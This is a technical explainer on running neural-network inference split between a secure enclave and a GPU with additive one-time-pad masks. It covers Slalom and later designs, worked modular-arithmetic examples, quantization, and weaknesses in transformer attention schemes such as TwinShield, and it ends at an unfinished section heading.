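# Split neural-network inference between a secure enclave and a GPU with additive masks

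## Background: enclaves, GPUs and what the split protects

Split inference runs a neural network on a machine whose owner must not learn everything the network handles. It divides each run between an enclave and a graphics processor (GPU) in that machine. The enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is an isolated region of the main processor whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The GPU does neural-network arithmetic many times faster, but the owner can read the memory it works in. The enclave masks numbers by adding random ones, sends them to the GPU for the heavy arithmetic, and then removes the effect of the masks from the results. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018; formally published in 2019) started this line of work.

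### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. The weights are numbers set during training. They stay the same between runs, and a company that has spent millions on training wants to keep them secret. The activations are the values the network computes between its input and its final output. They change with every input, and they also reveal the input. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) trained an attack model on the unmasked activations of a large language model, and it reconstructed prompts with almost 80% accuracy.

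The simplest layer is the fully connected one. It multiplies a list x of m numbers by an m × n table W of weights to get xW. Each of the n outputs is the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, so the layer requires m·n multiplications.

A convolution does much the same thing locally, which suits images. Its input is a grid h points high and w points wide, with c_in numbers, or channels, at each point (a color photograph has three). A window of k × k points slides over the grid. At each stop, the layer multiplies everything in the window by a fixed set of weights and adds up the products. Each set of weights gives one output number per point, so c_out sets give c_out numbers. Tramèr and Boneh break this into two steps, first laying out all the windows as the rows of a large table and then multiplying that table by the weights. So a convolution is a matrix multiplication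 too, and it takes h·w·k²·c_in·c_out multiplications. With a 3 × 3 window, a 224 × 224 grid and 64 channels in and out, that is about 1.85 billion.

Both kinds of layer are linear, meaning that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for any x and r. (Many layers also add a constant, the bias, which the enclave can handle by itself.) The technique depends on linearity. If the GPU receives x + r instead of x, where r is random, it returns f(x) + f(r), and the enclave can subtract f(r) to get f(x).

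Non-linear steps sit between the linear layers. The most common, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. ReLU(3) + ReLU(−5) is 3, but ReLU(3 − 5) is 0, so subtracting after a ReLU doesn't reliably undo a number added before it. The enclave therefore does these steps itself on unmasked values. This takes little computation, since a ReLU after the convolution above processes each of 3.2 million numbers only once. For VGG16, an image classifier that researchers often use as a benchmark, Tramèr and Boneh found that non-linear steps take about 1.5% of the computation on a single CPU thread. If the other 98.5% took no time, the network would run about 67 times faster. Real systems gain much less, because masking and moving the data also take time.

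Large language models mostly fit the same division. Their big matrix products with fixed weights are linear, while normalization and softmax (which turns scores into proportions) are not. Attention, the step in which a model relates the words of a text to one another, fits less well because it multiplies two secret activations together.

### What an enclave is, and what attestation proves

Slalom used Intel's SGX, an enclave technology in which the processor reserves a region of memory and blocks access to it from any code outside the enclave, including the operating system and anything the machine's administrator runs. The processor keeps this memory encrypted and decrypts data only as it reads it in.

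*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) classifies enclaves by what they isolate. SGX and Arm's TrustZone isolate individual processes. Intel TDX, AMD SEV (whose current version is SEV-SNP) and Arm CCA isolate a whole virtual machine, with its own operating system, from the host that runs it. TrustZone, the usual choice on phones, splits the processor into a normal world, where Android and the apps run, and a secure world that the normal world cannot access.

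Remote attestation lets a remote user distinguish a real enclave from a program that imitates one before relying on its isolation. In the exchange that Intel (2024) describes for SGX, the party about to release a secret sends the enclave a challenge. The enclave returns a quote, a signed cryptographic measurement of what the processor loaded into it. The other party verifies the signature, checks how up to date the platform is, and applies its own policy before trusting the enclave. Auditors will see terms from the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, in which the enclave is the attester, the quote is evidence, and the party deciding whether to trust the enclave is the relying party.

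A valid quote proves that the enclave runs on real hardware, in an up-to-date TEE, from the expected initial state, according to *Introduction to SGX* in the documentation for Gramine, which runs ordinary applications inside SGX. It does not prove that the code is sound, so an enclave whose program reuses its masks will still produce a valid quote.

### Memory and speed

Enclaves are much faster than systems that compute directly on encrypted data, but much slower than unprotected GPUs. Gazelle, a system of the first kind, took 3.5 seconds per image on an eight-layer network, while Tramèr and Boneh's enclave ran the same network at 450 images a second. On MobileNet, a network designed for small devices, their enclave processed 16 images a second and their GPU processed 900.

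Limited memory caused part of that gap. SGX processors of the time reserved 128 MB, of which enclaves could use 96 MB, as Intel's *Unable to Find the Size of Enclave Page Cache (EPC)* explains. VGG16's weights alone need about 550 MB. An enclave that exceeds its limit has to keep swapping encrypted pages in and out. Tramèr and Boneh got no speed-up on VGG16 from extra threads, presumably because each thread needed its own memory.

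This limit has largely gone on servers. Intel changed how SGX encrypts memory and dropped the on-chip hash tree, which had kept the protected region small but also detected tampering. According to Gramine, the first server chips without the tree have no integrity protection against someone who interferes with the memory hardware, and a later generation has only a 28-bit check on each cache line. Intel still describes the memory as integrity-protected. A cloud operator has physical access to its own servers, so an auditor should ask which generation is in use. Intel also dropped SGX from desktop and laptop processors around 2022, so it no longer makes sense to deploy Slalom on the kind of machine it originally ran on.

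Virtual-machine enclaves have never been limited to a small, fixed amount of memory. With Intel TDX, the Linux kernel sets aside about 1/256 of system memory for bookkeeping and makes the rest available for protection, according to the kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. AMD's SEV-SNP tracks memory ownership in a table with a 16-byte entry for each 4 KB page, also 1/256 of memory, and the kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption* requires the table to cover all system memory. Arm CCA adds a "realm" world that neither the normal world nor TrustZone's secure world can access (*GuaranTEE*, 2024). Arm designed realms so that existing virtual machines can move into them. CCA is the newest of the five. Microsoft has built it into a server chip and planned to rent out machines with that chip during 2026, according to heise online's *Azure Cobalt 200*.

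Secure memory remains tight on TrustZone, though the limit is partly the manufacturer's choice. The hardware protects eight contiguous regions of memory, and Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *TZ-LLM* that existing systems typically reserve them when the device starts. Claiming more memory later is slow. In *FlexServe*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed 6.44 seconds to allocate 8 GB of contiguous memory on a development board, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation. On microcontrollers, fitting a whole network in the secure world is generally infeasible, according to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026).

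| Enclave | What it isolates | Memory available | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | A process | At most 256 MB before 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable chips; now up to 512 GB per socket, with 64 or 128 GB on some models | Intel |
| Arm TrustZone | A secure world beside the normal one | 16–64 MiB in OP-TEE, a common secure operating system; tens of kilobytes on microcontrollers | *GuaranTEE*; *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* |
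| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | System memory, less about 1/256 | Linux kernel documentation |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | System memory, less about 1/256 | Linux kernel documentation |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine (realm) | Scales with the size of the model | Arm |

More memory does not make a CPU as fast as a GPU. Batan Arachchige and colleagues ran two language models of three to four billion weights in a TDX virtual machine and found that running everything there took almost twice as long as splitting the work with a GPU. Slalom's gain from splitting on SGX was larger, at four- to elevenfold with masking and result checks. The networks and masking differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but part of the difference is plausibly that TDX avoids constant page-swapping. On phones, the gap is still wide. Wu and colleagues found that, for a 128-token prompt, the computation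 before the first word of an answer from Llama 3.1 8B took 30.06 seconds on the CPU in TrustZone's secure world and 1.94 seconds in the normal world with the device's neural accelerator, which is used there instead of a GPU.

### Two settings with opposite secrets

Split-inference designs use similar techniques to protect different things, and a design that is sound in one setting can be useless in another.

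In the cloud setting, a user sends private data, such as a medical scan or a prompt, to a server that someone else runs. The operator controls the operating system and the GPU, and knows the model because it owns it or because the model is public. The goal is input privacy, meaning that the operator learns nothing about the user's data. Tramèr and Boneh formally require that, for any two inputs, no efficient procedure can distinguish what the operator sees in the two runs. Their operator may also deliberately return wrong answers. Batan Arachchige and colleagues assume a milder, "honest but curious" operator, which follows the protocol but tries to learn about the user's data from what it sees.

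In the edge setting, a company ships its model to a phone, a car or a customer's own server, and the owner of that device is the adversary. The goal is model confidentiality, which means the owner does not learn the weights. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe how attackers can extract models from phones by reverse engineering or by dumping the device's memory. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, assume that the owner fully knows the architecture and the protocol, and can observe, intercept and change everything that passes between enclave and GPU. The owner also supplies the inputs, so they can run the network on any data they choose, as often as they like.

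| | Cloud operator | Device owner |
|---|---|---|
| User's input and the final answer | Hidden | Known |
| Original weights | Known | Hidden |
| Network architecture | Known | Known |
| Weights as the GPU holds them | The originals | A disguised version |
| Masked activations and the GPU's raw answers | Visible | Visible |
| Masks and their effects on the answers | Hidden | Hidden |

Slalom is designed for the cloud and leaves the weights on the GPU in plain form. On a phone, the owner could read those weights, and the masks would only hide the owner's own data from them. Edge designs therefore disguise the weights too. They still need to mask activations, because someone who could read the plain inputs and outputs of a linear layer with m inputs could solve for all its weights using only m linearly independent inputs and their outputs.

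The settings can overlap. For example, Wu and colleagues protect both the weights and the user's data against an attacker who has taken over the phone's operating system.

In both settings the proofs assume that the enclave leaks nothing and cannot be tampered with. If an enclave leaks its masks, no masking scheme can protect the data. The proofs exclude side channels, which are leaks through the way a computation runs, such as its timing or memory access pattern. Tramèr and Boneh call these a minor concern for neural networks, because a standard network performs the same operations whatever the input. That is a fair argument against attacks that watch a program's branches and memory accesses, but it does not cover attacks on speculative execution, in which the processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed. Tramèr and Boneh concede that such attacks damage SGX. *RMPocalypse*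 (Schlueter and Shinde, 2025) shows another way an enclave can fail, by attacking SEV-SNP during the setup of the table meant to stop the host from tampering with a guest's memory mappings. Wang and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on memory, since TrustZone does not encrypt it.

### From Slalom to the current designs

*Amulet* (2025) credits Slalom with inspiring many of the systems that followed. *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2019) was an early successor in the cloud setting. ShadowNet, SOTER, SLIP and TransLinkGuard focused on hiding the model on a user's device, and TSQP made that compatible with the low-precision weights common on phones. TwinShield extended outsourcing to attention and softmax, and SpliTEE replaced Slalom's masks with calibrated noise so that the network could keep using ordinary floating-point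 arithmetic. Saini and colleagues later broke systems that build their masks from a small stored set, and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke ArrowCloak, a scheme for disguising weights. Some high-end GPUs now have their own enclave mode, which competes with splitting inference between an enclave and a GPU.

### The one-time pad

The enclave hides activations from the GPU with a one-time pad, an old cryptographic technique. Suppose activations are digits from 0 to 9 and addition wraps around, so that 7 + 5 gives 2. To hide an activation of 7, the enclave draws a mask at random from the ten digits, say 5, and sends the GPU 2. Anyone who sees the 2 learns nothing about the activation, because each of the ten possible activations would have produced it under exactly one mask, and all ten masks were equally likely. For this to work, the mask must be uniform over a finite set,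 the addition must wrap around, and each mask must be used only once. If the enclave uses the same mask for two activations, an observer can subtract one masked value from the other to get the difference between the activations.

Neural networks normally compute with floating-point numbers, which do not wrap around. Slalom therefore rounds activations and weights to integers and works modulo a prime, which Saini and colleagues describe as standard practice for such masks. Slalom also generates its masks from a short secret seed with a pseudorandom generator, whereas a textbook pad would use truly random numbers. The guarantee therefore holds only against observers with a feasible amount of computing power, which is the usual standard for encryption.

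## Masking, offloading and unmasking a convolution

A one-time pad hides an activation from the GPU. Because convolution is linear, the enclave can still recover a useful result from what the GPU returns.

### Why the mask comes off

Write x(u, v, c) for the number in channel c at grid point (u, v). Write W(i, j, c, o) for the weight that links position (i, j) of the window and input channel c to output channel o. The output at point (u, v) in channel o is

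Conv(x, W)(u, v, o) = Σ W(i, j, c, o) · x(u + i, v + j, c),

where the sum runs over all window positions and all input channels. (Mathematicians flip the window before sliding it. Neural-network libraries usually don't, and it makes no difference here.) Now replace x with x + r, where r is a mask of the same shape. Each term W · (x + r) splits into W · x + W · r. Collecting the terms in x and the terms in r gives

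Conv(x + r, W) = Conv(x, W) + Conv(r, W).

The last term is the correction, which the enclave computes in advance and subtracts from the GPU's result. The derivation uses only the distributive law and reordering of additions. Both are valid for integers modulo a prime, so the equation is exact there even when values wrap around. In floating-point arithmetic both hold only approximately, which is one reason to quantize the activations and weights first by rounding them to scaled integers.

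The enclave must also know W before the input arrives so that it can prepare the correction. The weights change after every batch during training, so Tramèr and Boneh conclude that their precomputation works only for inference.

### Slalom's protocol, layer by layer

In Slalom, the operator and the enclave both hold the weights of every layer, but only the enclave holds a secret seed. In the offline phase, the enclave expands the seed into a mask r for each linear layer. It treats the layer as a matrix product with weights W and computes the correction u = rW. It encrypts the corrections and stores them in the server's ordinary memory or on disk. It doesn't need to store the masks, because it can regenerate them from the seed.

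The online phase starts when the user sends an input to the enclave over an encrypted channel, which the two have set up with the help of attestation. For each linear layer:

1. The enclave holds the layer's input x in plain form. It regenerates r, computes x + r modulo p, and sends the sum to the GPU.
2. The GPU multiplies the sum by W and returns (x + r)W. The operator now holds the masked input, the weights and the answer. The answer adds nothing to the other two, since anyone who has them can compute it.
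3. The enclave fetches and decrypts u, then subtracts it from the answer. Only the enclave holds the result, xW.
4. The enclave tests the result with Freivalds' check, a cheap randomized test for matrix products, and stops if the test fails.
5. The enclave applies the non-linear step. This gives the next layer's input, which stays inside until a new mask covers it.

After the last layer, the enclave sends the output to the user over the encrypted channel.

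Each layer has its own mask, which is used for only one input. Tramèr and Boneh's privacy proof first assumes that the masks are truly random. Each masked input is then uniform regardless of the activation, so what the operator sees has the same distribution for any two user inputs. Dishonest answers can corrupt the next layer's input, but they don't help the operator read the data, because the operator sees that input only under a fresh mask. The proof then replaces the random masks with the generator's output, a change that no efficient procedure can detect.

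For VGG16, offloading moves more than 50 MB per image between the enclave and the GPU, which is tolerable only because both are in the same machine. The GPU's arithmetic took at most 10% of Slalom's running time, so a faster GPU would hardly have helped. The main bottleneck was the enclave's masking, unmasking and checking.

Designs for the edge setting follow much the same steps. In the comparison by Saini and colleagues, ShadowNet and SLIP add a mask to the layer's input as Slalom does, and TransLinkGuard also shuffles the masked array. SOTER instead sends the input unmasked and multiplies the layer itself by a secret number.

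*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) adds a mask before a convolution and removes it afterwards, with the convolution's kernels disguised and mixed with decoys. Its pseudocode contains a mismatch that an auditor should look for in any such system. The offline algorithm computes the correction for a single global mask, while the online algorithm draws a new mask for each input and still subtracts the stored correction. The two algorithms are consistent only if every input uses the same mask, in which case the mask is not a one-time pad.

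### A worked example modulo 97

This example uses a one-dimensional, single-channel input (3, 5, 2) and a two-number window with weights (2, −1). Arithmetic is modulo 97. The numbers 0 to 48 stand for themselves and 49 to 96 stand for −48 to −1, so the weight −1 becomes 96. Direct computation gives the outputs 2·3 − 5 = 1 and 2·5 − 2 = 8.

Suppose the enclave draws the mask (40, 90, 17).

| Quantity | Calculation | Value modulo 97 | Who holds it |
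|---|---|---|---|
| Input | | (3, 5, 2) | Enclave |
| Mask | | (40, 90, 17) | Enclave |
| Correction | 2·40 − 90 = −10 and 2·90 − 17 = 163 | (87, 66) | Enclave |
| Masked input | Input plus mask | (43, 95, 19) | Enclave and GPU |
| GPU's answer | 2·43 − 95 = −9 and 2·95 − 19 = 171 | (88, 74) | Enclave and GPU |
| Result | 88 − 87 and 74 − 66 | (1, 8) | Enclave |

The result matches the direct computation. As with any one-time pad, every possible input is consistent with the values the GPU receives. For example, the input (10, 20, 30) with the mask (33, 75, 86) would have produced the same three numbers.

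Masked values can wrap around safely, but the true result must not. With the input (30, 5, 2), the first output should be 55, but the enclave would read it as −42. Slalom avoids this by using a prime modulus near 16.8 million, which is larger than any value its networks compute.

### Bias, padding and other practical cases

Real layers have features that the derivation left out. Most are harmless as long as the GPU and the correction treat them the same way, but the bias should be included only in the GPU's computation. With a bias b, the GPU returns xW + rW + b. Subtracting rW leaves xW + b, so the bias needs no correction of its own, as Batan Arachchige and colleagues point out. If the correction is computed by running the whole layer on the mask, bias included, subtracting it removes the bias from the result. In the example, a bias of 4 changes the GPU's answer to (92, 78). Subtracting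 (87, 66) gives the correct result, (5, 12). Running the layer with its bias on the mask gives (91, 70), and subtracting that gives (1, 8), which lacks the bias.

Stride is the distance the window moves at each step. A stride of two skips every second output, but each remaining output is still a weighted sum, so the derivation holds if the correction uses the same stride.

Zero padding surrounds the input with zeros so that the window can reach the edges. Padding the example gives (0, 3, 5, 2, 0) and the outputs (−3, 1, 8, 4). If the GPU pads the masked input with plain zeros, it gets 54 and 38 at the two ends. The correction, padded the same way, has 57 and 34 there, and subtracting them gives the correct outputs, −3 and 4. The plain zeros reveal nothing because the location of the padding is already public. The enclave could instead pad the input before masking it, so that the border is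 masked too. If the GPU's input is padded one way and the correction is computed for the other, only the outputs near the border will be wrong, and a test that checks only the middle of an image will miss the error.

Batch normalization turns an output y into γ(y − μ)/σ + β, where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, fixed by training, and γ and β are its learned scale and shift. A builder can fold this into the preceding convolution by multiplying that channel's weights by γ/σ and replacing its bias b with γ(b − μ)/σ + β. Tramèr and Boneh did so where the network allowed it. Folding changes the weights, so the builder must do it before computing the corrections. Normalization in transformers divides by a spread computed from the current activations, which makes it non-linear, so it cannot be folded and stays in the enclave.

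Average pooling replaces a block of neighboring numbers with their mean, and it is linear except for the division. Modulo 97, dividing by 2 means multiplying by 49, which turns 8 into 4 but 7 into 52 rather than 3.5. The GPU should therefore return the sum, and the enclave should divide after unmasking. Max pooling keeps the largest number in the block, but masking doesn't preserve the order of the numbers. Under the masks 40 and 10, the activations 3 and 5 become 43 and 15, so the GPU would pick the first and the enclave would recover 3 instead of 5. There is little reason to offload either kind of pooling, because it takes little compute and the data usually has to return to the enclave for a ReLU anyway.

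Networks for small devices often split a convolution in two. A depthwise convolution applies one k × k filter to each channel separately, and a pointwise convolution then mixes the channels at each point with a 1 × 1 window. Both are linear, so masking works, but it saves the enclave less work than in a full convolution. In the layer from the previous section, with 3 × 3 windows and 64 channels in and out, the enclave masks 3.2 million numbers and unmasks as many. For each masked number, the GPU does 576 multiplications in a full convolution, 64 in a pointwise one and 9 in a depthwise one.

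MobileNet normally has an activation function between the two halves of each separable convolution. Tramèr and Boneh also tested a version without it, which makes the two halves a single linear operation. The enclave can then mask the input of the first half and unmask only the output of the second. This reduced the number of values entering and leaving linear layers from 10.5 million to 6.7 million per image. With masking but without result checks, Slalom ran this version 5.0 times faster than the enclave alone, compared with 13.0 times for VGG16, which uses full convolutions.

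Residual networks send an activation down two branches and add the results before the next non-linear step. The enclave runs the protocol on each branch, adds the two unmasked results and applies the non-linear step itself. If one branch passes its input along unchanged, the enclave keeps a copy. Tramèr and Boneh report private runs of such networks at 4.4 to 9.0 times the speed of the enclave alone. Those timings come from a preliminary implementation that performed all the operations but did not construct the corrections properly. They therefore measure speed but do not show that the private system works.

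### Why ReLU and softmax stay in the enclave

The enclave cannot remove a mask after the GPU applies a ReLU. In the worked example, the activation 5 reaches the GPU as 95, which stands for −2, so a ReLU there would return 0. That 0 would reveal only that the masked value was in the negative half of the range, which is consistent with about half of all possible activations. The enclave also cannot remove a mask after the smoother activation functions used in language models, such as SiLU.

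Softmax computes e^x for each score x and divides each result by the total. Adding the same mask to every score would not change the output, but it would leave the differences between the scores exposed, and those differences determine the output. Adding a separate mask to each score multiplies each term in the total by a different unknown factor, so the enclave cannot recover the correct proportions by subtraction.

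For image classifiers this hardly matters, because the non-linear steps are so cheap. In transformers, softmax is a large part of the work.

### Transformers: the projections

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, repeats one block many times. In Llama 3.2 3B, each block multiplies activations by fixed weights in seven places, called projections, and Slalom's masking works unchanged on all of them. Three projections produce the queries, keys and values that attention uses, and a fourth processes the output of attention. The other three, called gate, up and down, belong to the feed-forward part that follows.

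The three attention inputs are computed from the same array, so the enclave can send that array once, under one mask, and subtract a different correction from each of the three results. This doesn't break the rule against reusing masks, because only one masked array leaves the enclave. The gate and up projections can share a mask in the same way, which reduces the block to four exchanges. Between these projections and the down projection, the block multiplies two secret arrays element by element. The enclave can't remove masks by subtraction after that step either, but the step takes few enough multiplications for the enclave to do it itself.

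Batan Arachchige and colleagues also looked at Qwen, Gemma 3 and Mistral models. These differ in normalization, activation functions and attention windows, but all their projections are linear. The researchers keep the down projection in the enclave because of how they calibrate their noise, even though it is also linear.

### Attention multiplies two secrets

Attention multiplies the matrix of queries by the transposed matrix of keys to get the scores, applies softmax, and multiplies the resulting proportions by the matrix of values. In both products, each factor depends on the user's input. Call the two factors A and B, and mask them with R and S. The GPU returns

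(A + R)(B + S) = AB + AS + RB + RS.

To recover AB, the enclave needs RS, AS and RB. It can compute RS in advance, but AS and RB each contain a matrix that doesn't exist until the input arrives. Computing either one online takes as many multiplications as computing AB, so the enclave would do twice the work that offloading was meant to avoid.

A small example modulo 97 shows the gap. Let A = 3, B = 5, R = 40 and S = 17. The GPU multiplies A + R = 43 by B + S = 22 and returns 73. The enclave subtracts RS = 680, which is 1 modulo 97, and gets 72. The correct product AB is 15, and the extra 57 is AS + RB modulo 97.

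The enclave can't safely send S to the GPU, because the GPU already holds B + S and could subtract S to recover B. This rules out having the GPU compute (A + R)S, which contains the term AS.

TwinShield, the system that Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEE and Crypto-protected Accelerators*, built for transformers, sends the masks in disguise. The enclave picks secret numbers a and b. It stacks aR underneath A + R and shuffles the rows, then places bS beside B + S and shuffles the columns. The GPU multiplies the two enlarged matrices, and the enclave undoes the shuffles. This gives four blocks: (A + R)(B + S), b(A + R)S, aR(B + S) and abRS. The enclave divides out a and b and computes

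AB = (A + R)(B + S) − (A + R)S − R(B + S) + RS.

In the example with a = 2 and b = 3, the GPU receives two pairs of numbers, (43, 80) and (22, 51). It multiplies each number in the first pair by each number in the second, modulo 97, and gets 73, 59, 14 and 6. Dividing the last three products by 3, 2 and 6 modulo 97 gives 52, 7 and 1, and 73 − 52 − 7 + 1 = 15.

The GPU does four times the multiplications of the plain product, which it can usually afford. The enclave only scales, shuffles and adds.

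TwinShield also offloads the exponentials in softmax, which Xue and colleagues found take 92.9% of the time softmax needs in the enclave. The enclave sends x − r to the GPU, receives e^(x − r), and multiplies it by a stored e^r to get e^x. It then does the summation and division itself.

They timed four models on a server with SGX and an Nvidia A40 GPU. For two of them, the seconds per run were:

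| Method | BERT-Base | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the enclave | 1.294 | 113.4 |
| Only products with fixed weights on the GPU | 0.858 | 72.53 |
| TwinShield | 0.174 | 14.77 |
| TwinShield with result checks | 0.216 | 18.60 |

Offloading only the projections saved about a third of the time, and offloading attention as well brought the saving to almost 90%. Part of the gain comes from SGX being slow. On the same processor outside SGX, BERT took 0.492 seconds on the CPU alone and 0.095 seconds with TwinShield, a speed-up of 5.2, compared with 7.4 inside SGX.

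### Whether TwinShield hides anything

Batan Arachchige and colleagues accept TwinShield's masking of the projections, which is the same as Slalom's. They object to its scalars and shuffles, which have no security proof and which they call "ad hoc and susceptible to algebraic attacks".

Xue and colleagues argue that A + R is a one-time pad and therefore looks just like aR, so an attacker would have to guess how the enclave shuffled the rows. They put the security at about 13,471 bits for a 128-row matrix and an 8-bit scalar. (Their formula actually gives about 1,692. The larger figure is what comes out if the 8 bits multiply the count of permutations instead of adding to it.)

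The attacker doesn't have to guess the whole permutation, though either number would be ample if they did. A + R and aR each look random alone, but both contain the mask R, so the enclave has in effect used it twice. An attacker can take any two rows that reached the GPU, guess a, divide the second row by a, and subtract the result from the first. If the guess is right, a row of A remains. The attacker can easily recognize it because its entries are small compared with p, as they must be for the attention scores to fit. A wrong guess leaves numbers scattered over the whole range.

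With 256 rows and 255 possible scalars, there are about 17 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can try in seconds. Drawing the scalar *a* from the whole field raises the count to about a trillion, which is still feasible. Xue and colleagues suggest using different scalars for different rows and adding random rows. Using different scalars does not hinder an attacker who tests rows two at a time, and adding rows increases the search only with the square of the number of rows. As described, TwinShield's attention step should not count as protecting the user's data.

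In the softmax step, Xue and colleagues draw r from the finite field, which spans a range of about 65,536 with their scaling. Double-precision numbers overflow just above e^709, so the enclave cannot store e^r for most of these masks. If x − r wraps around, the result is also wrong by a factor of about e^65,536. An implementation therefore has to draw r from a much narrower range, but then x − r is no longer uniform and the one-time-pad argument doesn't apply.

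### Checking attention without hiding it

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by giving up confidentiality. Its system, VeriAttn, sends queries, keys and values to the GPU unmasked. The GPU computes the scores, the exponentials and the product with the values, and the enclave only checks the results. This protects users from an operator who tampers with the computation, but not from one who reads their prompts.

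VeriAttn's measurements still matter for private designs because they include the plain split, which computes attention's matrix products on the GPU and softmax in the enclave. The tests used four models of 3 to 14 billion weights in a TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H20 GPU. On a 6,000-token prompt, the plain split computed attention more slowly than the enclave did by itself. VeriAttn was 3.05 to 3.49 times faster than the enclave alone and 4.19 to 4.62 times faster than the plain split.

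The reason is the size of the score matrix. Models usually divide attention into heads that each work with 64 or 128 numbers per token. At 128, one head's queries for a 6,000-token prompt contain 768,000 numbers, but its score matrix contains 36 million. The GPU has to send all the scores to the enclave for softmax and then receive the results. With TwinShield's enlarged matrices, the GPU would return 144 million numbers. Xue and colleagues found that TwinShield's advantage on BERT grew with input length, from 2.8 times the enclave's speed at 64 tokens to 10.7 times at 256 with result checks, but this may not hold for prompts of thousands of tokens.

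Chen and colleagues describe adding masks to VeriAttn as an open problem. Existing schemes unmask after each linear layer. VeriAttn is fast because the GPU runs several dependent steps, some of them non-linear, before the enclave unmasks anything, and no known correction can remove the masks after such a sequence.

Two other approaches change what the GPU computes. *Amulet* shuffles the tokens with a secret permutation and multiplies by secret matrices that cancel when queries are multiplied by keys. Softmax on the shuffled scores gives the right proportions in shuffled order, so the whole attention block can run on the GPU. However, the GPU then has the true scores in shuffled order. That may be acceptable on a phone, where the owner already knows the input and the secret is the model, but it protects a user's prompt much less than a one-time pad would.

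*TEESlice* (2024) replaces some attention modules with a linear version that avoids multiplying two secrets, so ordinary masks work. Replacing all of them would greatly reduce accuracy, so the method trains a weight for each module that indicates how much the module depends on true attention, and replaces only those with low weights. This requires retraining the model, and the remaining modules still need another kind of protection.

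A builder who needs input privacy with an existing model has to offload the projections and keep attention in the enclave, as Batan Arachchige and colleagues did. The enclave's work then grows with the square of the prompt's length.

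## Choosing the number format and the distribution of the masks

The masks described so far come from a finite set of numbers in which addition wraps around. Neural networks normally run in floating point, but random floating-point masks leak information about the activations, and large ones also make the activations less accurate.

### Why random real numbers are not a one-time pad

Suppose an activation is either 0 or 10, and the enclave adds a mask drawn uniformly from the real numbers between 0 and 100. A masked value of 105 must come from 10, because 0 plus a mask is never more than 100. Similarly, a masked value of 4 must come from 0. Both activations are equally likely to produce a masked value between 10 and 100, so an observer learns nothing from it. For either activation, the masked value reveals it one time in ten.

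A wider range makes this rarer but can't rule it out. With masks up to 10,000, the chance falls to one in a thousand, but one run of VGG16 feeds 9.1 million numbers into its linear layers, so it would still happen to about 9,100 of them. Ruling it out would require a uniform distribution over all the real numbers, which doesn't exist.

Wide masks also destroy small activations. A 32-bit float holds 24 significant binary digits, so the gap between neighboring floats grows with their size. Just above 2^20 (1,048,576), the gap is 0.125. If the enclave adds an activation of 0.3 to a mask of 1,048,576, it stores 1,048,576.25. If it adds 0.05, it stores the mask unchanged, so the activation is lost before the GPU receives anything. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the gap at that size is 8,192.

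### Scaling, rounding and the prime

Slalom avoids both problems by computing with integers modulo a prime. It converts each activation or weight x to round(2^8 · x), which gives a resolution of 1/256. An activation of 1.3 becomes 333 and a weight of −0.7 becomes −179. Their product is −59,607. Because both factors are scaled by 2^8, the product is scaled by 2^16 and represents −0.9095, close to the exact answer of −0.91. Slalom scales biases by 2^16 so that they can be added to these products. After unmasking, the enclave divides the result by 2^8 and rounds it, which restores the original scale for the next layer.

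Tramèr and Boneh use the prime p = 2^24 − 3. True results must not wrap around, and they found that scaling by 2^8 kept every value in their networks below 2^24. Layers that produce negative outputs need a stricter limit, because half of the field must represent negative numbers. True results must then stay within about ±8.4 million. Multiplying activations and weights that are each scaled by 2^8 gives results scaled by 2^16, so real outputs must lie between −128 and 128. An output of 130 would come back as −126, with no error message. Adding one bit of precision to both activations and weights shrinks the permitted range from ±128 to ±32.

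Running sample data shows whether typical outputs fit, but an unusual input may still exceed the range. In a transformer, the builder can rule that out for projections that follow a normalization step. Batan Arachchige and colleagues prove that a normalized array of d numbers, before the model applies its learned scales, has a Euclidean length of at most √d. For Llama 3.2 3B, d is 3,072, so the length is at most about 55.4. Once the learned scales are multiplied into the rows of weights, an output cannot exceed 55.4 times the length of the row that produces it. If every such row is shorter than about 2.3, with a small allowance for rounding, no input can make these outputs wrap.

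Slalom uses floating-point arithmetic even for integers because processors do it so efficiently. The field elements fit in ordinary 32-bit floats, which represent every integer up to 2^24 exactly, and so do the sums when the inputs are unmasked. But a masked input can be any number up to p, and its product with a weight can be far larger than 2^24. The GPU therefore computes in double precision, which is exact for integers up to 2^53. If the weights are smaller than 1, the integers that represent them are at most 2^8 and each product is at most 2^32, so the GPU can add about two million products before it has to reduce the sum modulo p.

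Rounding cost Slalom's image classifiers very little accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, Tramèr and Boneh measured these percentages:

| Network | Correct label ranked first: original → quantized | Correct label in first five: original → quantized |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.0 → 70.6 | 90.0 → 89.5 |
| MobileNet | 70.7 → 70.5 | 89.6 → 89.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9 → 76.4 | 92.4 → 92.2 |

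No loss exceeds half a percentage point. Losses have been larger for language models: Batan Arachchige and colleagues cite up to 1.9% for those that Xue and colleagues quantized for TwinShield. Small weights may be part of the reason. At a scale of 2^8, a weight of 0.02 becomes 5, which represents 0.0195, and any weight below 0.00195 in magnitude becomes 0.

### What Slalom's privacy theorem proves

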